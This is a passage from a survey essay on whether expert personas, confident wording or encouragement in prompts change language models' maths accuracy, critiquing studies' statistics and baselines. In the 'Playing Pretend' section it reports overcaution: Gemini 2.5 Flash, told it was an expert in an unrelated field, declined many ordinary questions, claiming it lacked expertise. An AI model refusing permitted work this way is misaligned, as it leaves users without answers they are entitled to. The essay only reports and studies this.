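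A defender of the theory could reply that some of those slips are also imitation. The training text contains worked solutions by careless people, and a model that imitates them might make errors it could have avoided. If a careful persona raised the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 99%, the chance of getting all ten right would rise from 82% to 90%, so the effect of a persona would grow with the length of the calculation. This argument is reasonable, but the experiments on Alpaca and the toy transformer did not test it.

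A later study, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), used probes to predict whether six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer questions correctly. For each model, the researchers took the average activations for trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, subtracted the average for those it got wrong, and used the difference as a direction that predicts success. This direction also predicted success on questions about cities and birth years, and on single sums such as 5 plus 2. On the multi-step problems of GSM8K, its predictions were close to chance, and more trivia data did not help.

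So these models' internal signal of whether they will answer a factual question correctly carries over to one-step arithmetic but not to multi-step problems. If a persona works by selecting among answers the model already knows, it should stop helping at roughly the same point. Success on maths problems does have its own internal signal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes directly on maths questions, and their predictions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.85 on MATH and 0.77 on GSM8K, where 1 is perfect. These probes may simply detect how hard a problem is, which a persona prompt cannot change.

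The best evidence that a model can infer skill, as opposed to truthfulness, comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million games between people, with no player ratings in the text. A probe on the larger model distinguished strong players (rated above 2050) from weak ones (below 1550) with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the same probe on an untrained network. The model estimated the players' skill because this helps to predict their next move.

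Karvonen then pushed the activations towards "strong player" or "weak player" and had the model play against a chess program set to its lowest level. From the normal starting position, the unmodified model won 69.6% of games, compared with 72.3% when pushed towards strength and 11.9% when pushed towards weakness. From positions reached by 20 random moves, the unmodified model won 16.7%, compared with 43.2% when pushed towards strength. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like those of poor players, so the model continued as a poor player would. In normal games the model was probably already close to its limit, because the average player in its training data was better than it was.

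By analogy, a skilled persona should help a maths model most when something in the prompt has made it imitate a weak author, and do little when the model is already using its full ability. An unskilled persona can lower accuracy in either case. However, Karvonen changed the activations directly, so that result doesn't show whether a sentence in English can have the same effect.

### Does a label mark reliable authors?

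The label in a persona prompt can help only if the model has learned to connect it with good work. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, show that models can learn such connections on their own. They trained models on invented biographies, of which one eighth were useful and recurred often enough to learn. The rest were junk, about so many different people that each person rarely appeared twice. Because of the junk, the models stored only one twentieth as much useful knowledge.

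The researchers then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had learned from training alone that the text after the token was useful.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this on real web text. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with each document's website address placed before the text, but left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. They then tested the model with different addresses placed before the questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 60.9% with the address of Factmonster, a trivia site. With 1,000 questions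 per test, the gap between the two sites is about 3.3 standard errors. On three other tests, the score was 4.0 to 4.6 points higher with Factmonster's address than with 4chan's.

This is the persona effect that the theory predicts, produced by a label of a few characters, but it depended on how the model had been trained. When Gao and colleagues chose a suitable address for each of ten tests, the average score rose by 0.5 points for the model trained with addresses and by 0.1 points for a standard model trained without them. Even the larger gain is less than one standard error if the runs are treated as independent. None of the ten tests is a dedicated maths benchmark, although MMLU includes some maths.

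They also found that replacing each site's address with a random string during training, the same one for all its pages, improved the model as much as the real addresses did. The benefit came from marking which documents were from the same site, which doesn't require a meaningful name.

People who write good proofs rarely introduce themselves as experts. Their skill shows in their notation and the order of their steps, so a worked example in the prompt might signal expertise better than "You are an expert in math" does. An instruction-tuned model will probably treat that sentence as a request to behave like an expert. Whether this makes its arithmetic more reliable or only makes it sound more like an expert depends on what its later training rewarded.

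### The default assistant

Andreas's encyclopedia and the toy arithmetic concern models trained only to predict text. The further training that chat models receive may already provide the accuracy that users want from an expert persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out this view. A model first learns to simulate many characters, as Andreas describes. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, by reinforcing responses that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful.

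Their example is a programming model fresh from its first training, which can write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation of the preceding text. Later training brings out the ability. If the same holds for maths, a chat model already imitates someone trying to get the answer right. In the invented example above, the model might imitate the careful writer 95% of the time by default and score 88%. A perfect persona prompt would then add 2 points, while one that always produced a careless writer would subtract 38.

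This view agrees with that of Joshi and colleagues that models draw on clusters of authors in their training text, but the two views differ on how much a prompt can affect which cluster a model draws on. This view also explains some mistakes that no persona would fix. Marks and colleagues attribute errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to limits of the underlying model, which lacks the ability to portray a competent character accurately.

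Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this default character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, averaged the activations for each role, and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant lay towards one end of this direction, and roles such as bard and trickster lay towards the other. The model's ordinary behaviour was almost at the professional end, 0.03 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles.

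An expert persona is therefore very close to the model's default. When Lu and colleagues gave the models expert-like roles such as researcher, debugger or lawyer, they typically still identified themselves as AI assistants while offering the relevant expertise. A confident persona may be further from the default. In two of the three models, the five roles least like the default included two confident ones, the zealot and the narcissist, but also the fool.

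In long conversations, the models stayed close to their default character when users asked for help with code or other well-defined tasks, and drifted away from it when the conversation was emotional or philosophical. The user's latest message predicted fairly well how close a model was to the default. A maths problem is a very well-defined task, so it may pull the model back towards the default whatever the prompt said first. Lu and colleagues did not test this with persona prompts on maths, and they conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the default, so a strong enough prompt could still move them.

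Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It works best if later training mostly brings out abilities the model acquired from its authors, and the evidence for that is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in ordinary text. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability. They expect that much more training of this kind could teach models things they did not get from any author. The author a prompt evokes would matter less for maths skill acquired in that way.

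## Does telling a model it is an expert raise its maths score?

Telling a chat model it is an expert should add little to its score if it already answers much as a competent professional would. Early experiments gave conflicting results. One team found that GPT-3.5 solved more word problems when told to play a maths teacher, while another tried 162 roles on other models and found none that reliably helped.

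### The early disagreement

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5 six sets of arithmetic word problems. To set up the persona, they put the same short exchange before every problem. The user tells the model that it is "an excellent math teacher" and that the user is one of its students, and the model replies as the teacher, welcoming questions. The researchers had the model write several such replies and picked the one that seemed most immersed in the role. They also tried "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt that asks for a chain of thought without a persona.

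| Benchmark | Problems | Baseline | Step by step | Maths teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| MultiArith | 600 | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| SingleEq | 508 | 98.2% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| AddSub | 395 | 88.6% | 86.6% | 91.1% |
| AQuA | 254 | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |

The teacher prompt scored higher than the baseline on four of the six sets, and on the other two the baseline was already above 97%. Assuming the runs are independent, the gain of 8.5 points on SVAMP is 4.7 standard errors, the gain of 10.3 points on AQuA (five-option algebra questions) is 2.4, and the gain of 2.2 points on GSM8K is only 1.3.

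In one SVAMP problem, Robin has 21 packages of gum and 45 of candy, with 9 pieces in each, and the question is how many pieces of candy there are. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 added the gum to the candy and answered 594. With a teacher persona, it multiplied 45 by 9 and got 405.

The role's maths expertise seems to have had little to do with the improvement. Kong and colleagues tried seven other roles on AQuA and SVAMP. The police officer role scored the same as the mathematician role on SVAMP (82.3%) and got one fewer question right on AQuA, and the farmer role did about as well as the police officer. Roles that implied weakness did worse than no role. A "careless student" scored 68.7% on SVAMP, and a "math rookie" scored 45.3% on AQuA. But both prompts said that the character makes mistakes, so a model that followed them would make some.

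Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, including lawyer, mathematician, mother and friend, on open models from four families. They used 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects, three of them mathematical. In a regression across all the models, no role did significantly better than asking the question without a role, and some did worse. None of the roles had a significant effect on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B.

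A role that matched the question's subject scored only 0.4 points higher than one that didn't. The researchers give no separate result for maths, so a benefit confined to the three maths subjects could have gone unnoticed.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, cite an earlier version of that study, under another title, as evidence that matching personas help. Their own results were mixed. For each question, they asked the model to recommend a job for the person who should solve it, then told the model that it had that job. This raised average scores over the same six arithmetic sets by 1.2 points for GPT-4, 1.7 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.9 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. But Llama 3 did worse on three of the six. In one of their examples, the model recommended a civil engineer for a maths question about a construction project, and got the answer wrong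 in that role.

### A stronger baseline

A persona might help only because it makes the model work more carefully through the steps. Kong and colleagues take this view and call role-play an implicit trigger for a chain of thought. A fair test therefore compares the persona with a prompt that asks for the steps directly. Part of the persona's gain remains in this comparison. The teacher persona scored 7.5 points higher than the direct prompt on SVAMP (4.2 standard errors) and 9.9 points higher on AQuA (2.3 standard errors). On GSM8K it scored 1.4 points lower, a gap well within chance.

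The AQuA result is weaker than it looks. With the plain instruction "you are a math teacher", GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, a gain of 3.6 points over the baseline, which is less than one standard error. The researchers then tried three longer versions on the same 254 questions and used the best one for their main result. The last improvement, from 61.4% to 63.8%, amounts to six questions and came from adding one sentence about exploring the wonders of mathematics.

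They also let the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy to 65.0% with the step-by-step prompt and 68.1% with the teacher prompt, so the gap shrank from 9.9 points to 3.1. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a persona raised GPT-4's accuracy on AQuA by an average of 6.6 points, but by only 2.4 when the answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts. A persona may therefore help partly by making answers more consistent, which voting also does.

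Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested a persona prompt that tells the model it is an expert in some role and should think step by step before answering. They compared it with the ordinary step-by-step prompt on 20 non-reasoning models. On GSM8K, the persona prompt scored higher for 15 of the 20 models, and the average gain across all 20 was 1.0 point. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for a small model from IBM.

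Each of those scores comes from the best of several prompts. For most models, the researchers tried two roles, each placed before the question, after it or both, and reported only the highest-scoring of the six combinations. On GSM8K, a score of about 80% has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the paired difference between two prompts has about the same standard error, as Wang's rule of thumb suggests, the best of six prompts with no real effect would beat the baseline by about 1 point on average, which is at least as large as the observed gain.

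The paper's largest reported gain, 44 points, comes from AQuA. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% when told to think step by step and 67.3% with a persona. But guessing would score 20% on AQuA, and the same model solved 85% of GSM8K, so the low baseline is much more likely to reflect a grading failure than an inability to do algebra. The grading program takes the first token that looks like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a solution beginning with "A train" could be graded as answer A.

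OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also had odd results on AQuA. It scored 80.3% on the bare question, 67.7% when told to think step by step and 82.7% with the expert persona. The gain from the persona is therefore 15 points over the step-by-step prompt but only 2.4 over the bare question.

Khan and colleagues also gave six of the models roles unrelated to algebra. In the poet role, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 78.7% to 20.1% and Gemma 2 9B's from 55.5% to 3.9%. Since 3.9% is far below what guessing would score, many of the responses must have lacked a readable answer option, perhaps because they were in verse. In the politician role, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.5%, answering two more questions correctly than it did as an expert.

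Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the AQuA score of all six models, by 0.4% to 5.8%. The comparison is biased towards "expert", because the researchers had already picked the combination of role and position that worked best with that word.

### Three measures of a good persona

*Principled Personas*, by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, defines how a model should respond to a persona and measures how far real models depart from that standard, whereas most of these studies look for the persona that scores highest. The paper tests nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, three each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Nine of its 27 tasks are maths (GSM8K, the seven subjects of MATH, and the maths part of MMLU-Pro), and they contain 7,670 of the 21,575 questions.

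Advantage(*p*, *T*) is the model's accuracy on a task *T* with a persona *p* minus its baseline accuracy. If the persona is an expert in the task's field, the advantage should be zero or more. It need not be positive, because a good model should do its best without being told it is an expert.

Their measure of robustness is the lowest advantage among a group of personas that have nothing to do with the task:

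Robustness(*T*) = min Advantage(*p*, *T*), over all irrelevant *p*

The groups are 12 names and 6 favourite colours, and the ideal value is zero.

Fidelity asks whether personas that should differ in skill do so in the right order. The researchers rank the personas by, say, level of education, rank them again by accuracy, and compare the two orders with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

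Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. If the whole order is reversed, τ is −1. The same measure applies to how closely the expert's field matches the task and to how specialised the expert is.

Some expert personas are fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in algebra", while others are tailored to each question. To tailor them, a separate model, Gemma 2 27B, read the question and named three fields of expertise, each narrower than the last. For a question about the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, the fields might be maths, number theory and modular arithmetic.

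Expert personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B had the best results. None of the tailored experts significantly hurt its performance on any task, and the moderately narrow ones improved it on 37%. The narrowest experts hurt Gemma 2 27B's performance on 22% of tasks and improved it on half as many.

Averaged over all models and tasks, fixed experts gave a small gain that was not statistically significant, while tailored experts with medium or narrow fields gave a significant one. Each step towards a narrower field added 0.8 points. Each step towards a closer match with the task added 0.2 points, so replacing an unrelated expert with a matching one added 0.4. Zheng and colleagues found the same gain from matching with other questions and several other models.

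Each extra level of education in the persona added 0.7 points. At that rate, the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level would add 3.5 points, although the graduate persona broke the pattern. Scores for the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the order of education on 51% to 88% of tasks. Smaller Llama and Gemma models, and Qwen models of every size, mostly showed no significant pattern.

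All these averages include law, history and psychology as well as maths, and the effects varied by subject. Expert personas helped or did no harm in history for every model, but in physics and engineering they hurt or failed to help. Like maths, physics and engineering involve calculation, so the overall average may make expert personas look more effective in maths than they are.

Irrelevant details lowered scores more than expertise raised them. In the worst case, adding a name or a favourite colour lowered the score by almost 30 points. The share of tasks on which these details had a significant effect ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5-3B with colours) to 59% (Llama 3.1 70B with colours and Llama 3.1 8B with names).

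Taking the worst of a group exaggerates the problem. If each colour had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by luck, the worst of six would do so on up to 14% of tasks. Chance could therefore explain Qwen's result, but not the 59%. An earlier study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models and on all five datasets, results varied more across personas than across paraphrases, which suggests that personas do more than add the usual noise of rewording.

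A 30-point loss because of a favourite colour is hard to explain as a change in ability. As on the earlier benchmarks, some of the loss may come from formatting, because the grader searches for fixed text patterns that a model may leave out if it starts talking about green.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to stop irrelevant persona details from affecting the models' answers. They either told the models that such details should not matter, or had them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer using the persona. These methods made the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, less sensitive to irrelevant details. Across all nine models, however, they reduced the benefit of expert personas without improving robustness.

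### Two studies that found harm

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. Accuracy fell in all four broad subject groups. They argue that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling what it learned in pretraining. In line with this, models tuned more heavily to obey system prompts lost more accuracy.

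Most of MMLU is not maths, and the paper's separate evidence on maths is limited. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model marks out of ten. The expert persona lowered the maths mark by 0.10. MT-Bench has only ten maths questions, each with one follow-up, so a single bad answer can lower the mark by more than that.

In one of the paper's examples, the small model Mistral-7B had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 and earned 9 marks, but with a maths persona it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one, and earned 1.5. That mistake alone would lower Mistral's average over all twenty answers by almost 0.4, about four times the reported drop.

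The proposed explanation also fits the other MT-Bench results poorly. With an expert persona, marks rose by 0.40 in the reasoning category and by 0.60 in science and engineering. Hu and colleagues attribute those gains to better structure and tone, which raise the marking model's scores. They may well be right, but then the marks mix correctness with presentation and are weak evidence about whether an expert persona helps or harms maths.

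The researchers also tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on that large model's written reasoning. Every persona improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the matching field had no advantage over a random one. The researchers suspect that any extra text at the start prompts a longer chain of reasoning. They do not list maths among the categories that improved.

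*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes a more careful experiment on six OpenAI and Google models. The researchers asked every question 25 times under each prompt. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test in biology, physics and chemistry, and 300 from the engineering, law and chemistry parts of MMLU-Pro. These are not maths questions as such, though some need calculation.

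No expert persona reliably improved any model on GPQA Diamond, even when the persona's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score rose with all five expert personas. The engineering expert added 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no similar gains.

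Even in the baseline, the system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measures what naming a field of expertise adds to that general praise. The gain over a question without that praise could be larger.

The low-knowledge personas did more harm. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored lower on GPQA Diamond when prompted as a layperson, a young child or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". The toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead gained 9.8 points as a young child (*p* = 0.005), but with dozens of comparisons, one such result by chance would not be very surprising.

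When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in 10.56 of the 25 trials per question on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Refusals earn no marks, so the model's score could fall a long way without any change in its ability to answer the questions. The same could happen to someone who asks maths questions with a system prompt written for a history tutor.

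### Different problems, similar averages

A persona can change many answers while barely changing the average score. In one comparison on AQuA, apparently with Llama 3 8B, Kim and colleagues found that 15.75% of answers went from wrong to right with the persona and 13.78% went from right to wrong. That is 40 questions gained and 35 lost out of 254. The net gain of five questions is 2.0 percentage points, with a paired standard error of √75/254, or 3.4 points, so the comparison is not good evidence that the persona helped.

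Zheng and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. Accuracy rose a great deal when they used the answer key to pick the best of the 162 roles for each question. But someone who guesses 162 times at a question with four options will almost certainly hit the right answer at least once. If the benefit is real, it should be possible to predict which role will help, so the researchers tried to do that. They trained one classifier to choose the best role for each question and another to recognise the question's subject, and also tried the role whose wording was most similar to the question. Most of these methods did little better than choosing a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

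Another way to use the differences is to have the model solve each problem with and without a persona, then judge which solution is better, as Kim and colleagues did. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on GSM8K this way, compared with 93.0% without a persona and 94.1% with one. When judging, the model was told to solve the problem itself before comparing the solutions, so it in effect had a third attempt.

The same three researchers went further in *Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026), which combines the two prompts while the model is still writing. At each step of a solution, the model writes one continuation with the persona and one without it. A program keeps the continuation in which the model was more confident, adds it to the solution, and repeats the process until the solution ends. Its measure of confidence for a continuation of *n* tokens is

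Δ = (1/*n*) Σ ( *P*₁ − *P*₂ )

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at each position. A large gap means that the model saw no close alternative.

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of 5.13 points, is for Llama 3.2 3B's average score across five tasks, two of which are maths. The results for GSM8K alone are below. "Random choice" means the program picked one of the two continuations at random at each step.

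| Model | No persona | Persona | Random choice | Persona Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.1% | 63.6% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% | 77.0% | 84.7% | 85.8% |

Both Llama models did worse with the persona than without it, but did better when the two prompts were mixed. The persona must therefore sometimes have supplied a good step that the plain prompt missed. Random choice also produces about half of the gain, so confidence accounts for only part of it.

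The researchers also replaced the persona's continuation with an ordinary second attempt, in which the model picked its words with some randomness. They tried three methods of adding the randomness. On AQuA, Llama 3.2 3B scored 44.9% with the persona and 44.5%, 40.2% and 38.6% with these methods, so the persona beat the best of them by one question. On a task that involves joining the last letters of words, it beat the best of them by 3 points.

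### Why the results differ

The table compares a persona with no persona on the two maths benchmarks that three of the studies share, in percentage points.

| Study | Model | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | +2.2 | +10.3 |
| *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* | GPT-3.5 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* | GPT-4 | +1.1 | +6.6 |
| *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* | Llama 3 8B | +2.5 | +4.9 |
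| *Persona Switch* | Gemma 2 2B | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| *Persona Switch* | Llama 3.2 3B | −1.6 | −11.4 |
| *Persona Switch* | Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | −9.8 |

Most of the variation is on AQuA. With 254 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is about 4.4 points, so we should expect results several points apart. AQuA is also multiple choice, and a model can lose marks by naming an option before it has finished working or by never naming one clearly. GSM8K answers are numbers, and the benchmark has five times as many questions. Its results are closer together, mostly within 3 points of zero.

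The loss of 6.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K is too large to be chance. But when Khan and colleagues tested the same model, it scored 0.8 points higher with an expert persona than with the bare question. The model alone can't explain that difference, so the persona's wording is a plausible cause. For both maths benchmarks, an appendix to *Persona Switch* lists a teacher who shows students how to join the last letters of words. This may be a copying error, because another appendix lists a maths teacher for AQuA. If the researchers did use the letters teacher on GSM8K, the loss shows the effect of a badly matched persona.

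Scores can vary even among personas that suit the task. Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3 on AQuA as a maths teacher, a mathematician and a maths tutor, and the three scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. When the model chose its own persona for each question, the scores from three runs had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Three runs are too few to measure this variation well, but the comparison suggests that a study with only one expert prompt could easily use an unusually good or bad one.

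Models differ in how readily they respond to personas. Llama 3.1 70B responded to both tailored experts and favourite colours, while Qwen models hardly responded to the 162 roles or to levels of education. A responsive model can become more accurate with a good persona and less accurate with a bad one. Model size does not reliably predict responsiveness. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models made better use of tailored experts but were no more robust to irrelevant details.

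The measured gain depends as much on the baseline as on the model. GPT-3.5's gain on GSM8K disappears when the baseline is a step-by-step prompt, and the average gain over 20 models shrinks to about what picking the best of six prompts would produce by chance. The main exception is SVAMP, where the teacher persona clearly outscored the step-by-step prompt. The farmer and police officer personas did too, so the cause was probably something in the conversational format and not the claim to know maths.

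The best evidence for expert personas is the gain from tailoring them to each question. But a tailored persona also reveals the problem's topic. "You are an expert in modular arithmetic" implies that the problem is about modular arithmetic, which may be a useful hint for a small model, especially when a larger model wrote the persona. Researchers could separate the effect of the hint from that of the claimed expertise by comparing this prompt with "This problem is about modular arithmetic" on the same questions.

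## Does confident, encouraging or doubtful wording change accuracy?

In this research, "confidence" can refer to certainty expressed in the prompt (such as "I'm certain it's"), the user's encouragement or doubt of the model, or the model's own report of how likely it is to be right, called verbalised confidence. The personas that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 in 2023 combined an attitude with the user's encouragement or doubt, so separating their effects requires other experiments.

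A change in the score counts as an effect of confidence only if it is larger than the change caused by a neutral rewording, and few of these experiments test a neutral rewording.

### Certainty in the prompt

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested 50 phrases, each placed between a factual question and the model's answer. After a question about the capital of France, the prompt might continue "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and the model had to finish the sentence. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (a set of Google queries) and the quiz show Jeopardy, plus 53 about capital cities. None of these is a maths test. The main model was a version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning.

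Across the four sets, GPT-3 averaged 40% after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt. These are some of its scores on TriviaQA:

| Words before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Online says it's" | 66% |
| None | 63% |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it's" | 56% |
| "I'm certain it's" | 42% |

On the 200 questions, "I'm certain it's" scored 21 points below the plain question, a gap of more than four standard errors. The hesitant phrase scored 7 points below the plain question, or about 1.4 standard errors, so inserting any phrase may lower accuracy somewhat. But the certain phrase scored 14 points below the hesitant one.

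Much of the loss in accuracy came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. The model scored 14% on the capital cities with "We realize it's", but 100% with many other phrases. Odd wording does not seem to explain the loss, because Zhou and colleagues measured how unlikely each phrase was under the model and found almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

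The researchers looked for an explanation in a popular collection of training text. On question-and-answer websites, phrases of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and phrases of certainty in questions. Someone asking for help might write "I'm sure it's the battery, but the new one doesn't work either", and someone who knows might reply "I think it's the alternator". Such pages would give a model few examples of "I'm sure it's" followed by a correct answer. This fits the theory that models infer an author from the text, but here the confident author is the one who needs help. The pattern is only a correlation, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a possible explanation.

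The effect was smaller in later models. On TriviaQA, hedges gave higher accuracy than phrases such as "I'm certain" by 7.6 points in GPT-3, 5.3 in its instruction-tuned successor text-davinci-003 and 2.9 in GPT-4. Both kinds of phrase were the opening words of the answer. A chat user normally writes only the question, so telling a chat model that it is confident may work differently.

### Encouragement

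The idea that encouragement might help comes from research on people. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can carry out a task. People with more self-efficacy tend to perform better, partly because they try harder, persist for longer and feel less anxious. Encouragement from a teacher or coach can increase it.

Studies of self-efficacy in students suggest a hypothesis about language models, because the training text contains many descriptions of people responding to encouragement, but they aren't evidence for it, because they only measure how belief affects students. A model that writes a single response to each question does nothing obviously comparable to staying up to practise. The closest thing to effort is probably the amount of reasoning it writes, which researchers can measure without any psychological theory. The analogy is also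 hard to refute, because studies of people have found that criticism can either raise or lower self-efficacy, depending on how the person takes it. A model that improves after criticism and one that gets worse would therefore both match some human result.

The best-known test of the idea is EmotionPrompt, from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). Li, Wang and colleagues wrote 11 sentences to add to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", and tried them with six models on 24 simple language tasks and 21 harder ones from the BIG-Bench collection. They report relative improvements of 8% on the simple tasks and 115% on the harder ones.

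Both figures come from choosing the best of the 11 sentences for each task after seeing the results. On the simple tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt, the average score was 51.65% with the original prompts and 55.24% with the best sentence for each task. The average over all 11 sentences was 51.98%, so a user who picked one in advance could expect to gain about a third of a percentage point. GPT-4's average fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

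The 115% matches the average of two very different gains on BIG-Bench. The best sentences improved the score by 17% with prompts written by people and by 213% with prompts written by an automatic method. The second gain is so large only because the score started low, rising from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. Neither collection is a dedicated maths benchmark.

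In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested 60 system messages on maths questions. Each message combined an opening, a task description and a closing, any of which could be left out. The openings included "You are highly intelligent" and "You are an expert mathematician", and the closings included "This will be fun!" and "I really need your help!". Three open models answered up to 100 GSM8K questions with each message, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The results for 100 questions are below.

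| Model | Step by step | No system message | Average of the 60 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No | 9% | 10.5% | 8–11% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 35% | 40.3% | 35–44% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 7% | 7.1% | 7–8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 47% | 45.4% | 41–49% |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 18% | 16.3% | 16–18% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 63% | 66.2% | 62–70% |

With no system message, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised scores by 26 to 45 points. Changing the system message never moved a score by more than 9 points. Positive messages improved Mistral's accuracy when it reasoned step by step, slightly lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on average, and improved Llama 2 70B's accuracy only when it reasoned step by step.

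Mistral's average gain of 5.3 points is the strongest evidence here that encouragement helps. But a score near 40% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points, and by Wang's rule of thumb the paired difference between two prompts has about the same standard error. The gain is also measured against a baseline with no system message. Some of the 60 messages contain only a neutral instruction such as "Solve the following math question", and a quarter tell the model to "think carefully". Mistral may do better with any system message, even one that isn't encouraging.

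A message's top score on 100 questions is a poor guide to its score on another 100. When Battle and Gollapudi tried each model's best message on 100 other GSM8K questions, accuracy fell from 43% to 23% for Mistral, from 47% to 25% for Llama 2 13B, and from 70% to 39% for Llama 2 70B. Picking the best of 60 messages could explain a drop of a few points, but not one this large, and the cause is unclear. Prompts from an automatic optimiser scored about as well on both sets, although the optimiser had used the second set to develop them.

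### Encouragement against provocation and criticism

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested GPT-3.5's personas in 2023, compared encouraging, provocative and critical wording in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*. They wrote six phrases of each kind. For example, they matched the encouraging "Your correct answer is much appreciated!" with the provocative "Show me the right answer" and the critical "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes".

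One of their 23 tasks is multistep arithmetic. They do not state the number of problems, but the scores for single phrases are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with 250 problems. The table gives the average for each type of phrase.

| Model | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8% | 59.4% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
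| Vicuna | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

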